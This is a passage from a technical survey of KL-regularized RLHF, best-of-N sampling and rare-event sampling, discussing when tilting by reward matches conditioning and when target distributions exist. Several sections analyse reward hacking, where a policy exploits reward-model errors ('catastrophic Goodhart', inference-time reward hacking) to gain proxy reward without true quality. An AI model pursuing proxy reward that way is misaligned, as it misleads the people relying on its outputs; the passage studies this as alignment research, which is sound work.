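Training also stops short of the optimum. One sign is mode collapse, in which a fine-tuned model finds one rewarding way to behave and neglects others that are equally good. The tilted distribution keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original proportions, so a collapsed model can't have reached it. Hubinger and colleagues accept mode collapse as evidence that trained models may depart from the theoretical limit in other ways too. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who found that an explicit KL penalty yields more proxy reward at a given divergence from the reference model, but no more true reward.

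One pattern observed during RLHF training does fit the tilted family. Bai and colleagues found that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s under the reference model, tilting raises its mean by s²/β and produces a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats. The gain is therefore s times the square root of twice the divergence. But Bai and colleagues measured models during training, and these intermediate models need not be tilted distributions, so the match is only weak support for the inference reading.

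Someone who favors the optimization reading can also answer the argument from collapse. When a system has to make a decision, always taking the best option is fine. If users want ten different suggestions, the reward can include variety. Staying close to the reference model would then help maintain exploration and keep outputs where the reward model is accurate. The usual reply is that nobody can yet write down a complete reward. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many rewards make sense only up to a point, and that maximizing one could exploit the judge.

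### Whether conditioning escapes the faults of RLHF

These positions came up in an online debate at the end of 2022. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, wrote that RLHF seemed no worse than prompting or filtering for getting helpful work from a model. A commenter, davidad, disagreed. Human raters tend to approve of answers that look well reasoned, even when they are confidently made up. Ordinary text that looks well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other sources. davidad argued that RL optimizes for looking well reasoned and can break this correlation, while filtering finished samples preserves it.

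Buck replied that RL with a KL penalty produces the reference distribution multiplied by a factor exponential in the overseer's approval, which shouldn't generally do more harm of this kind than picking the best of several samples. One reason to take this seriously is that both methods keep the reference model's mix of true and false answers at any given level of reward, and differ only in how often each level occurs. Buck later added that which method does worse at a given reward depends on how the score and the true value vary together.

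That difference can still be large. LawrenceC, another participant in the discussion, imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary ones, so the adversarial sentence appears about once in 10,000 draws. Tilting would need a β of about 21,700 to keep it that rare. The best ordinary sentence would then be less than half a percent more likely than the worst, so the reward would have almost no useful effect. Capping the reward at 100 removes the problem. Without the cap, a filter with its threshold above 100 would return the adversarial sentence every time.

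Hard conditioning on the top 1% can multiply the probability of any output by at most 100. LawrenceC related this to *quantilizers*, which sample from the best-scoring fraction of a distribution to bound the harm a mistaken score can do. He noted that KL-regularized RL also has a worst-case guarantee, but only for true rewards close enough to the proxy.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, offered an example in davidad's favour. A model's output is a weighted sum of three components, with weights that add up to one. Component A is true and persuasive, B is only true, and C is only persuasive. The overseer can measure persuasiveness but wants truth. A and B have a mean of 1, C has a mean of 2, and each component has a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of one third. The average output has persuasiveness 1 and truth 0.67. Outputs with persuasiveness 2 have an average truth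 of 1.17, and a filter would need about 60 draws to find one at least that persuasive. RL that adjusts only the weights puts all the weight on C, which also gives an average persuasiveness of 2 but an average truth of 0.

Paul Christiano replied in the same thread that this model cannot represent the conditional distribution, and that with a KL penalty, only a limit on the model's capability can produce such a mismatch. The example supports this, since the exact tilted distribution with an average persuasiveness of 2 has an average truth of 1.17, the same as filtering. The mismatch arises because the training method can change only three weights. Marks agreed that the example's model was not expressive enough, but doubted that real networks could approximate the tilted distribution well. He also doubted that his example explained the failures seen in RLHF, since picking the best of many samples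 produces similar failures.

Filtering may look safer than RL partly because people filter so weakly. LawrenceC pointed out that RL often finds sentences 30 or more nats from typical reference output, while nobody draws the ten trillion samples needed to select that strongly by filtering. He was not confident that such a search would be safe either. Erik Jenner argued that even at equal selection pressure, changing a network's parameters can break a correlation that sampling would preserve. Rohin Shah expected conditioning to have its own problem, because it can reach high scores only by sampling more and more extreme outputs.

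The exact optimum is thus less vulnerable to davidad's objection than a trained network is. But neither filtering nor tilting improves the judgement behind the reward. davidad's deeper worry was the gap between a rater's quick click and what a whole research group would conclude with unlimited time, and sampling accurately from the outputs that raters favor does not narrow that gap.

### Simulation: making a rare event typical, or measuring it

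The third community comes to the same mathematics from statistical physics. Dorman and colleagues observe that RLHF and rare-event sampling both maximize a reward accumulated along a trajectory, minus a KL divergence from the original process. They extend the parallel to direct preference optimization, which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

A physicist who studies a rare transition in a material usually wants to know about the original system. How often does the transition occur, and what do the trajectories that lead to it look like? Waiting for it in an ordinary simulation may take too long, so the physicist biases the simulation to make the event common and then corrects for the bias. The correction is *importance sampling*. For any quantity f,

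E_p[f(y)] = E_q[f(y) · p(y)/q(y)],

where q is the proposal, the distribution that actually supplies the samples, and p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight. The proposal must be able to produce every output that contributes to the average.

Such measurements matter for alignment. Dorman and colleagues point out that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs at high rates, and that later training pushes these outputs into the tails of the distribution. Ordinary testing then becomes less informative. If a harmful reply occurs once in ten million replies, a test of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of showing it. A service that generates a billion replies a day would produce it about a hundred times daily.

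The tilted distribution can serve as the proposal for importance sampling. Suppose the unwanted event has a probability of one in a million, the reward is 1 when it occurs and 0 otherwise, and β is set so that exp(1/β) is a million. About half of the tilted samples then show the event. Its original probability is estimated by the ratio of samples that show it to samples that don't, divided by a million. With 400 independent samples, the standard error is about 10% of the answer. Direct sampling needs about 100 million draws for the same precision.

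A developer who wanted the event, say a correct proof, would keep the tilted samples as the product. Someone who feared it would use the weights to estimate how often it occurs under the reference model. Both can use the same sampler, but its errors affect them differently. If the event takes two equally common forms and the sampler never finds one of them, the developer still gets correct proofs, with less variety, but the person measuring the risk gets half the true probability. The standard error computed from the samples remains about 10%, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

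A poor choice of reward, by contrast, does less harm in measurement than in alignment. Dorman and colleagues distinguish the target observable, the property under study, from the biasing observable, which steers the sampling. If the target requires a lot of computation, a correlated quantity that requires less can steer the sampling instead. The weights correct for the mismatch, provided they are accurate and the samples cover the event, so the main effect of a bad proxy is that more samples are needed. Alignment has no later correction, so the proxy's errors stay in the model that people use.

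Researchers who take the simulation reading therefore care most about the sampler's accuracy. They want error bars and evidence that the samples cover the event, whereas a training report might give only the average reward. Dorman and colleagues say that systematic study of atypical behaviour can become impractical for large systems, and they demonstrate their methods on TinyStories, a small model that writes children's stories. The approach also takes the event's definition as given, so a precise estimate of how often a classifier flags replies as dangerous is of little use if the classifier misses the dangerous ones.

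### The questions that divide the readings

When the reward is pass/fail and β is small enough, the optimum resembles ordinary conditioning. Most rewards are graded, so the inference reading needs an explanation of when soft reweighting and hard conditioning agree. It also requires the posterior to exist. If the reward model's errors are large often enough, the normalizing constant Z is infinite, and neither the posterior nor a unique optimum exists.

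Even when the target exists, a controller may not be able to reach it, given what the controller can change. If an exact controller could reach it, the practical approximation may still settle somewhere else, as the weights in Marks's example did. Someone who treats the problem as optimization may accept that if the outputs are good, but anyone who relies on the properties of a posterior needs to know how far the trained model is from the target. This error is hardest to measure when the event is rare, because the sampler may never draw the samples that would expose a mistake.

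## When reweighting by reward is the same as conditioning on an event

With a pass/fail reward and a small β, tilting by the reward gives nearly the same distribution as conditioning on a pass. Most reward models give graded scores, for which the natural event is a reward of at least some threshold c. Tilting towards high reward and conditioning on that event give different distributions.

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting shifts the distribution up by 1/β without changing its width. Conditioning on a reward of at least 2 removes everything below 2 and rescales the remaining 2.3%. The average reward is then 2.37, and most outputs score just above 2. Tilting with β = 0.42 gives the same average, but 35% of outputs score below 2 and 27% score above 3, compared with none and 6% under conditioning.

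The tilt costs 2.8 nats and the conditioning 3.8. The order is no accident. If a distribution q has the same average reward as p_β, the earlier identity for the KL-regularized objective reduces to

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(p_β ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ p_β).

So the tilted distribution is the closest one to the reference model with that average reward. The conditional distribution's KL divergence from the reference model is one nat larger, and that extra nat equals its divergence from the tilted distribution. Blumenthal and colleagues derive both tilting and hard conditioning by minimizing KL divergence while holding chosen averages fixed. Fixing the average reward gives the tilted distribution, and fixing an event's probability at 1 gives the ordinary conditional distribution.

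### Conditioning on an average

Tilting by a graded reward is still a form of conditioning, but the event concerns the average reward of many outputs. If a large batch of independent outputs from the reference model happens to have an unusually high average reward, then by the *Gibbs conditioning principle*, any one output in that batch looks like a draw from the tilted distribution.

The reason is Sanov's theorem. If n independent draws come from p, the probability that their observed frequencies resemble a different distribution q is roughly exp(−n · KL(q ‖ p)). Many distributions have the required average, but the tilted distribution has the smallest divergence from p, so it is exponentially more likely than the rest. Imre Csiszár proved a general version in 1984, and *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (Chetrite and Touchette, 2014) uses it as the starting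 point for work on random processes. With the bell curve, the principle is almost exact even for small batches, because given that n rewards average 2.37, each is Gaussian with mean 2.37 and variance 1 − 1/n.

The parts can also be the tokens of one text. Take 100 independent tokens, each "good" with probability 0.1, and condition on at least half of them being good. The odds of a good token must rise from 1 to 9 to even, so the tilt multiplies them by 9. If each good token earns a reward of 1, then 1/β = log 9, or about 2.2, and β is 0.455. Each token's divergence from the reference model is

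0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) = 0.511 nats,

which makes 51 nats for the text. The exact probability of at least 50 good tokens is 5.8 × 10⁻²⁴, or 53.5 nats. The missing 2.4 nats come from a factor that Sanov's theorem ignores because it shrinks much more slowly than the exponential.

Under exact conditioning, each token is good with probability 0.501, against 0.5 under the tilt. Any two tokens are nearly independent in both cases, so someone who looks at only a few tokens could not tell the two distributions apart. The difference is in the total number of good tokens. Conditioned text has exactly 50 good tokens 89% of the time, while the count in tilted text has a standard deviation of 5 and falls short of 50 in 46% of texts, which a user who needs every text to meet the quota would quickly notice. The conditioned distribution's divergence from the tilted one is 2.2 nats in total,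 or 0.02 per token.

The token version of the principle applies to rewards that add up over the text, such as a count of plain words or correct steps. A typical reward model scores the answer as a whole, so only the batch version applies.

### Processes with memory

Real tokens depend on one another. In *Nonequilibrium microcanonical and canonical ensembles and their equivalence*, Chetrite and Touchette (2013) worked out how much dependence the principle allows. They study Markov processes, in which the next move depends only on the current state, and condition on a quantity averaged over a long time T. One of their examples is the average velocity of a particle that a constant force pushes around a ring. For large T, the probability that the average is near a is roughly exp(−T · I(a)), where I is the *rate function*.

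By their criterion, some tilt is equivalent to the conditioning if I is convex at a, meaning that a straight line can touch the curve of I at a without rising above it anywhere. Where the curve is smooth, the right value of 1/β is its slope at a. For the 100 tokens, the slope at one half is log 9, as before. "Equivalent" means that the logarithm of the ratio between the two path probabilities, divided by T, goes to zero. The two processes have the same typical behaviour, but their fluctuations generally differ, as they did in the token example.

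The result also simplifies the controller. At finite T, the exact tilted process is a Doob transform whose rule changes with the time remaining. Chetrite and Touchette (2014) show that this rule settles into a fixed one when the end is far away, and they call the resulting process the *driven process*. It doesn't track a deadline or enforce a quota, yet its long-run average converges to a. A follow-up, *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes* (2015), describes this as meeting a "hard" constraint in a "soft" way.

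### When no β gives the intermediate rewards

Strong dependence between tokens can break the equivalence. Suppose the model's opening words commit it to one of two styles. Each of 100 tokens is good with probability 0.1 in the plain style, which occurs 99.9% of the time, and with probability 0.9 in the expert style. The rate function is then zero at both 0.1 and 0.9 and has a hump between them, so no line can touch it from below at one half.

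Lowering β from 20 to 8 raises the share of expert texts from 5% to 96%. The texts within each style hardly change, with about 11 good tokens in plain texts and about 91 in expert ones. Near β = 11.6 the average number of good tokens is 50 because half the texts are plain and half are expert, but a single text with about 50 good tokens is still extremely rare. The earlier β of 0.455, which made half the tokens good when they were independent, now gives expert texts in which 99% of the tokens are good.

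Conditioning on exactly 50 good tokens does produce such texts, nearly all in the plain style. Conditioning on *at least* 50 produces texts with about 90, because the most likely way to meet that condition is to choose the expert style. A designer who wants a middle value, such as a moderate reading level, has to set an upper limit as well or use a reward that peaks at that value.

Physicists encountered this problem when comparing systems at a fixed energy, which correspond to conditioning, with systems at a fixed temperature, which correspond to tilting. *Nonequivalent ensembles and metastability* connects the energies that no temperature produces with first-order phase transitions, in which a system jumps between two states. For one model of interacting particles, *Thermodynamic versus statistical nonequivalence of ensembles for the mean-field Blume-Emery-Griffiths model* shows that the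 equilibrium distributions at such an energy do not appear at any temperature. But whatever is typical under a tilt is also typical under conditioning on some value, according to *Equivalence and nonequivalence of ensembles* (2014).

The equivalence fails in a different way when a single part can occasionally have an enormous reward. A high average then usually comes from one such part, while the others look the same as they did before conditioning. Chetrite and Touchette exclude such processes from their theory.

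### Best-of-N sampling

Many developers use *best-of-N* sampling instead of tilting or setting a threshold. They draw N outputs from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. This method needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities.

Let F be the fraction of reference outputs that score no higher than y. If ties never occur, y wins when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-N multiplies its probability by N · F^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the divergence from the reference model,

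log N − (N − 1)/N.

Researchers long used this formula as if it were exact for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns a reward for 1. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N, but the formula gives 1.4 nats at N = 10 and grows without limit. The formula is accurate when no output is likely to appear twice among the N draws. This condition holds for long answers sampled a few hundred times but can fail for short ones.

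For the bell curve, best-of-69 has the same average reward as the tilt and the threshold discussed above:

| Distribution | Reward below 2 | Reward above 4 | Largest factor on any output | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted, β = 0.42 | 35% | 5% | no limit | 2.8 |
| Best-of-69 | 20% | 0.2% | 69 | 3.2 |
| Conditioned on reward ≥ 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 44 | 3.8 |

Best-of-N falls between the other two in divergence, but its upper tail is much closer to that of conditioning. This matters if the highest scores are mistakes. An output with a reward of 6 becomes about 91,000 times more likely under the tilt, but at most 69 times more likely under best-of-69. Best-of-N is therefore a fair approximation to the tilt for the average reward, but a misleading one for extreme outputs.

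Best-of-N and tilting give exactly the same distribution in some cases. The factor F^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) · log F), so best-of-N is always the exact tilt for a different reward, the logarithm of the output's rank, with β = 1/(N − 1). It matches the tilt for the original reward only if that reward is a rescaled log-rank. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this condition, which means that the reward has a maximum and the fraction of outputs below a given level falls exponentially as the level drops below that maximum. Pass/fail rewards also give an exact match if best-of-N breaks ties at random, because both methods then change only the proportion of passes. With a pass rate of one in a thousand, 3,000 draws reproduce the tilted distribution for β = 0.10.

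*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for long texts. It assumes that the m tokens of a text are independent and identically distributed and that the reward is a sum over tokens. If N grows as exp(mδ), where δ is the allowed divergence per token, then the divergence of best-of-N from the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero. The argument resembles Sanov's. The best of N texts is about as good as the rarest text one could expect to see among them, and its tokens have the tilted frequencies. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov chains whose reward is a sum over neighbouring tokens. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes the model that never leaves a style once it starts one.

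Neither theorem covers best-of-N at the values of N people use. To make half of the 100 independent tokens good, N would have to be about e⁵¹, or 10²². Best-of-100 has a divergence of at most 3.6 nats, and even a tilt with that much divergence would raise the share of good tokens only from 10% to 19%. The theorems also bound the divergence per token, so the total over a long text can still be large.

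Best-of-N and the tilt agree more closely in numerical tests at moderate N. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, Yang and colleagues found a divergence of at most 0.01 nats between the two for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Part of this agreement may come from how they define the reward. They use a log-probability, and the logarithm of a uniformly random number has exactly the distribution for which the two methods coincide. Agreement is weaker for the bell curve, where the divergence between best-of-69 and the tilt is 0.43 nats.

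Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, get closer to the tilt by making the number of draws random. Their *best-of-Poisson* method draws one output plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones. Averaging the powers of F over that random number gives a function close to an exponential in F. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method's KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 nats more than that of the tilt with the same average reward. They argue that assuming an even spread loses little generality, because one can replace any reward by its rank. But this replacement changes the target, because tilting by rank limits the factor by which any output's probability can increase, while tilting by a Gaussian reward does not.

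### A threshold, a price or a number of draws

Conditioning requires the designer to choose a reward threshold c. The reward then only has to be right about which outputs clear c, so errors in ranking the outputs above it do no harm. The number of draws needed is unpredictable, because a prompt on which the model almost never succeeds may take millions.

Only the ratio r/β matters, so a designer can choose β sensibly only if the reward has a meaningful scale. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns score differences from how often people prefer one answer to another, and a change in its training can stretch that scale. Best-of-N is unaffected by this because it depends only on the order of the scores, and the number of samples it needs is known in advance.

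The three choices also treat easy and hard prompts differently. Suppose the model passes one prompt half the time and another once in a thousand attempts. Conditioning on a pass gives a 100% pass rate on both, while a β of 0.145 gives 99.9% on the easy prompt and 50% on the hard one. Best-of-100 almost always passes the easy prompt and passes the hard one 9.5% of the time.

How far to push depends on how good the reward is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ, which the developer knows only through M pairwise comparisons. With a divergence budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

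σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2πM)}),

where π is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond roughly log(πM) nats, a larger budget brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, the predicted form fitted the results of both best-of-N and tilting well. Under this bound, doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 more nats, which for best-of-N means doubling N.

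## When the target distribution exists and when it is stable

The tilted distribution exists only if the partition function Z is finite and above zero, because the formula divides by it. Z is zero only if the reward is minus infinity on every output the reference model can produce, which can happen when a developer writes a hard constraint as a reward and no possible output satisfies it. Hard conditioning likewise requires P(A) > 0. An infinite Z is a more common problem, and it occurs when exp(r/β) grows faster than the probability of high rewards falls.

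### Rewards without an upper limit

Suppose the reference model's rewards have the density exp(−x) for x ≥ 0, so that the average reward is 1. Then

Z = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(x/β) dx = β/(β − 1)

for β > 1, and Z is infinite otherwise. The tilted rewards again follow an exponential distribution, now with mean β/(β − 1). That is 11 at β = 1.1 and 101 at β = 1.01. Lowering β by 8% multiplies the average reward by nine, and the KL divergence from the reference model rises from 7.6 nats to 95.

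At β = 1, no distribution maximizes the KL-regularized objective. An exponential distribution with mean m has a divergence of m − 1 − log m from the reference model, so its score is 1 + log m, which grows without limit as m increases. A training run would never converge, and its result would depend on when the developer stopped it.

If the chance of a reward above x is x⁻³ (for x ≥ 1), the target distribution doesn't exist for any β, because exp(x/β) grows faster than any power of x. With Gaussian rewards it exists for every β, since their tail falls faster than any exponential.

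If texts can be arbitrarily long, even a small reward per token can prevent the target distribution from existing. Suppose the reward is c per token and the reference model stops with probability 0.01 after each token, so its texts average 100 tokens. Each additional token multiplies the tilted weight of a text by 0.99 · exp(c/β). The weights have a finite sum, and the target exists, only if this factor is below 1, which means c/β < −log 0.99, or about 0.01005. The target's average length is 199 tokens at c/β = 0.005, 953 at 0.009 and about 19,900 at 0.01.

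### Events of probability zero

Hard conditioning on continuous data has a different problem. Let the brightnesses a and b of two pixels be independent standard Gaussian variables, and require a = b. This event has probability zero, so, as with the Brownian bridge, we have to accept pairs that almost match and then shrink the tolerance toward zero.

The answer depends on what "almost" means, a problem known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. If the difference a − b must be close to 0, the limiting density of a is proportional to exp(−a²), and the average size of a is 0.56. If the ratio b/a must be close to 1, the density is proportional to |a| · exp(−a²), and the average size is 0.89. Both limits describe pairs with a = b exactly, but the ratio condition allows wider gaps when the values are large, so it keeps more of those pairs.

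An exact constraint on an image therefore doesn't fully specify the target distribution until the designer states how the constraint is smoothed. A reward of −(a − b)²/2 with a small β provides one smoothing, and gives the difference version as β goes to zero. The noisy measurement that Denker and colleagues condition on is another. The Brownian bridge avoids the ambiguity because its constraint fixes the whole endpoint, so the shape of a small target around that endpoint has no effect in the limit. For the matching pixels, as for the bridge, the KL divergence grows without bound as the tolerance shrinks, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold reduction.

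The paradox does not arise for finished texts because there are only countably many. Any event that contains a text the model can write therefore has positive probability.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the problem of unbounded rewards to RLHF. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−sx) for every s > 0. Theorem 1 shows that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, then for any M and any ε > 0, some distribution has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

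The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. The x⁻³ tail has a mean of 1.5, and we use c = 10. With t = 1,000, the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from one in a billion to 1%, which raises the average reward by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. Under the exponential tail, the KL divergence stays near c nats however high the threshold.

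Theorem 2 shows that when tails are light, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to token-by-token policies. Together, these results imply that if utility is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and no more utility than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

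This result concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, so utility could grow too. If utility is also heavy-tailed, a low divergence rules out almost no outcomes. A reply under the forum version, *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, lists infinite utility combined with negative infinite error among the possibilities.

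Optimizing the proxy works much better when the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true utility V. The weight exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so under independence, tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by the true utility would. The error adds some KL divergence that doesn't increase utility, but it does no other harm. By Theorem 4, average utility therefore grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that utility has no upper bound. The theorem requires Z to be finite at every β, which holds for Gaussian rewards but not for exponential ones, although both are light-tailed.

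Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with conditioning on U ≥ t. When the sum of two independent quantities is extremely large and one has a much heavier tail, that one is nearly always the large one. The average utility therefore returns to its original value as t rises if the error is heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the intermediate case for best-of-N sampling with a bounded true reward. If the error has a Laplace distribution, whose two tails are exponential with scale b, then selecting for an extreme score only tilts the distribution of answers by the true reward, with KL coefficient b. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b = 0.5. The highest-scoring answer is then correct at most 76% of the time, however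 many samples the user draws.

### When the error depends on the quality of the answer

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. Without it, having light-tailed errors that average zero is not enough. In their counterexample, utility is a standard Gaussian variable, and the reward model makes Gaussian errors only when utility lies between −1 and 1. They state that average utility tends to 0 as the threshold on U rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because higher utility within that band still makes an output more likely to pass the threshold. With either limit, average utility does not grow as it does under Theorem 6.

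Tilting has the same weakness. Suppose half of the answers are good, with utility 1, and half are bad, with utility 0. The reward model is correct on average for both groups, but its Gaussian error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on good answers and 0.5 on bad ones. The average weight of a group with utility V and error deviation s is

exp(V/β + s²/(2β²)).

At β = 0.2, 88% of answers from the tilted distribution are good, but at β = 0.1, 88% are bad. Bad answers become the majority below β = 0.12, where the squared term outweighs the difference in utility. Z stays finite throughout, and the average proxy reward keeps rising as β falls. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, which can do worse than random choice if the error varies most on poor answers.

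Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why strong optimization lowered true quality in earlier experiments, even though open reward models appear light-tailed.

### Measurements of reward tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* reports evidence of light tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found none that would raise average reward much for a small KL divergence. A policy that wrote the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, the same as conditioning on an event with a probability of one in 630,000, and its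 average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

Later results mostly agree with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports 5,000 samples for each of two partial answers to a competition problem. The samples' scores under the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 have upper tails close to Gaussian.

Estimates of tail shape can be unreliable, though. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores, which can't be heavy-tailed because they lie between 0 and 1. Standard estimates still gave a tail index of 0.9 to 1.2, and any value above 0 indicates a heavy tail. After a transformation that removed the upper limit, estimates from the top 1% of scores were close to zero or slightly negative. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to change the index by 0.28, but with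 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

The shape of the tail also doesn't determine whether the top-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues used existing sets of 32 responses per prompt to test 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming problems, the top eighth of responses by score were less accurate than average. In one of the six, which used Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points.

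A sample of 16,000 outputs provides little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000. This is less of a problem for best-of-N. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-N until N approaches 1/δ. The exact tilt has no such limit, so a defect can have a large effect on it however small δ is.

### Finite, but decided by outputs nobody has seen

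Z cannot be infinite for a real language model, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length make it a sum over finitely many outputs. Dymetman lists this among the cases in which the optimum exists automatically. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, and call a reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it can take.

The reply is correct, but an engineering limit can then determine what the target looks like. With the earlier reward of c per token, a maximum length of 100,000 tokens and c/β = 0.02, about half of the texts in the target distribution run to the maximum, and the rest stop on average 100 tokens short of it.

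Rare errors in the reward can also dominate the target distribution. Suppose ordinary outputs have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a few garbled strings, with a total probability of one in a trillion, mistakenly receive a reward of 4. At β = 0.2, the garbled strings make up 0.002% of the tilted distribution. Their share rises to 37% at β = 0.12 and 99% at β = 0.1. A developer who examined a billion outputs of the reference model would almost certainly see none of these strings, so the reward model's average squared error on that sample would not reflect the mistakes.

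Smaller errors matter too when β is small. An error of ε in one output's reward multiplies that output's odds relative to any other output by exp(ε/β). For an error of 0.1, the factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1, 7.4 at β = 0.05, 148 at β = 0.02 and 22,000 at β = 0.01.

The objective is much more stable than the distribution. If the reward is never wrong by more than ε, the objective changes by at most ε for every distribution, so optimizing the wrong reward loses at most 2ε of the true objective, whatever β is. This loss equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the true target, so the divergence can be as large as 2ε/β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2, but the divergence can be 10 nats. When the problem is treated as inference, a slightly wrong likelihood can therefore produce a very different posterior.

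### Support

The *support* of the reference model is the set of outputs it can produce, and tilting can't add to it. This hardly restricts language models, because they compute probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each token's score and rescales the results, so every token gets a positive probability. Every string up to the maximum length therefore has positive probability, unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens or the computer rounds a tiny probability to zero. Conditioning is then well defined for practically any event a person could describe.

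This is a weak assurance. The best string in the search by Kwa and colleagues had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. Conditioning on that string is mathematically sound and gives a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats, but a sampler that waited for the string to appear would never finish in practice.

Some image generators turn noise into a picture by a fixed function, and fine-tuning that function can produce pictures outside the original support, which makes the KL penalty infinite. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the generator fixed and tilts the distribution of its input noise, which gives exactly the tilted distribution of pictures. The paper trains a network to approximate the tilted noise, and every picture still comes from the original generator. In the paper's tests, this raised the reward with less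 loss of image quality and variety than fine-tuning the generator did.

### Bounded rewards and other penalties

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as before. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so the garbled strings would stay below one output in 45 million. At β = 0.02 it is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to give useful protection. The limit therefore helps only if it is small enough relative to β.

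Kwa and colleagues warn that limiting rewards can misspecify the goal. For example, a trading system with capped rewards may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. The limit also has to apply to each output's reward. If a developer limits only the average reward, a policy can use a heavy-tailed proxy to bring that average close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, and the best policies then have about the same utility as the reference model.

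Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(q ‖ p) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_p[(q(y)/p(y))^α],

which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Under a limit on this divergence, the optimal distribution is proportional to p(y) · (r(y) − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and zero below it. For α = 2 the weight is simply the amount by which the reward exceeds t. This optimum exists whenever the reward's moment of order α/(α − 1) is finite. The x⁻³ tail, which admits no KL-regularized target at any β, passes this test at α = 2. Step-by-step sampling also survives, since the Doob transform works for any non-negative weight with a finite average.

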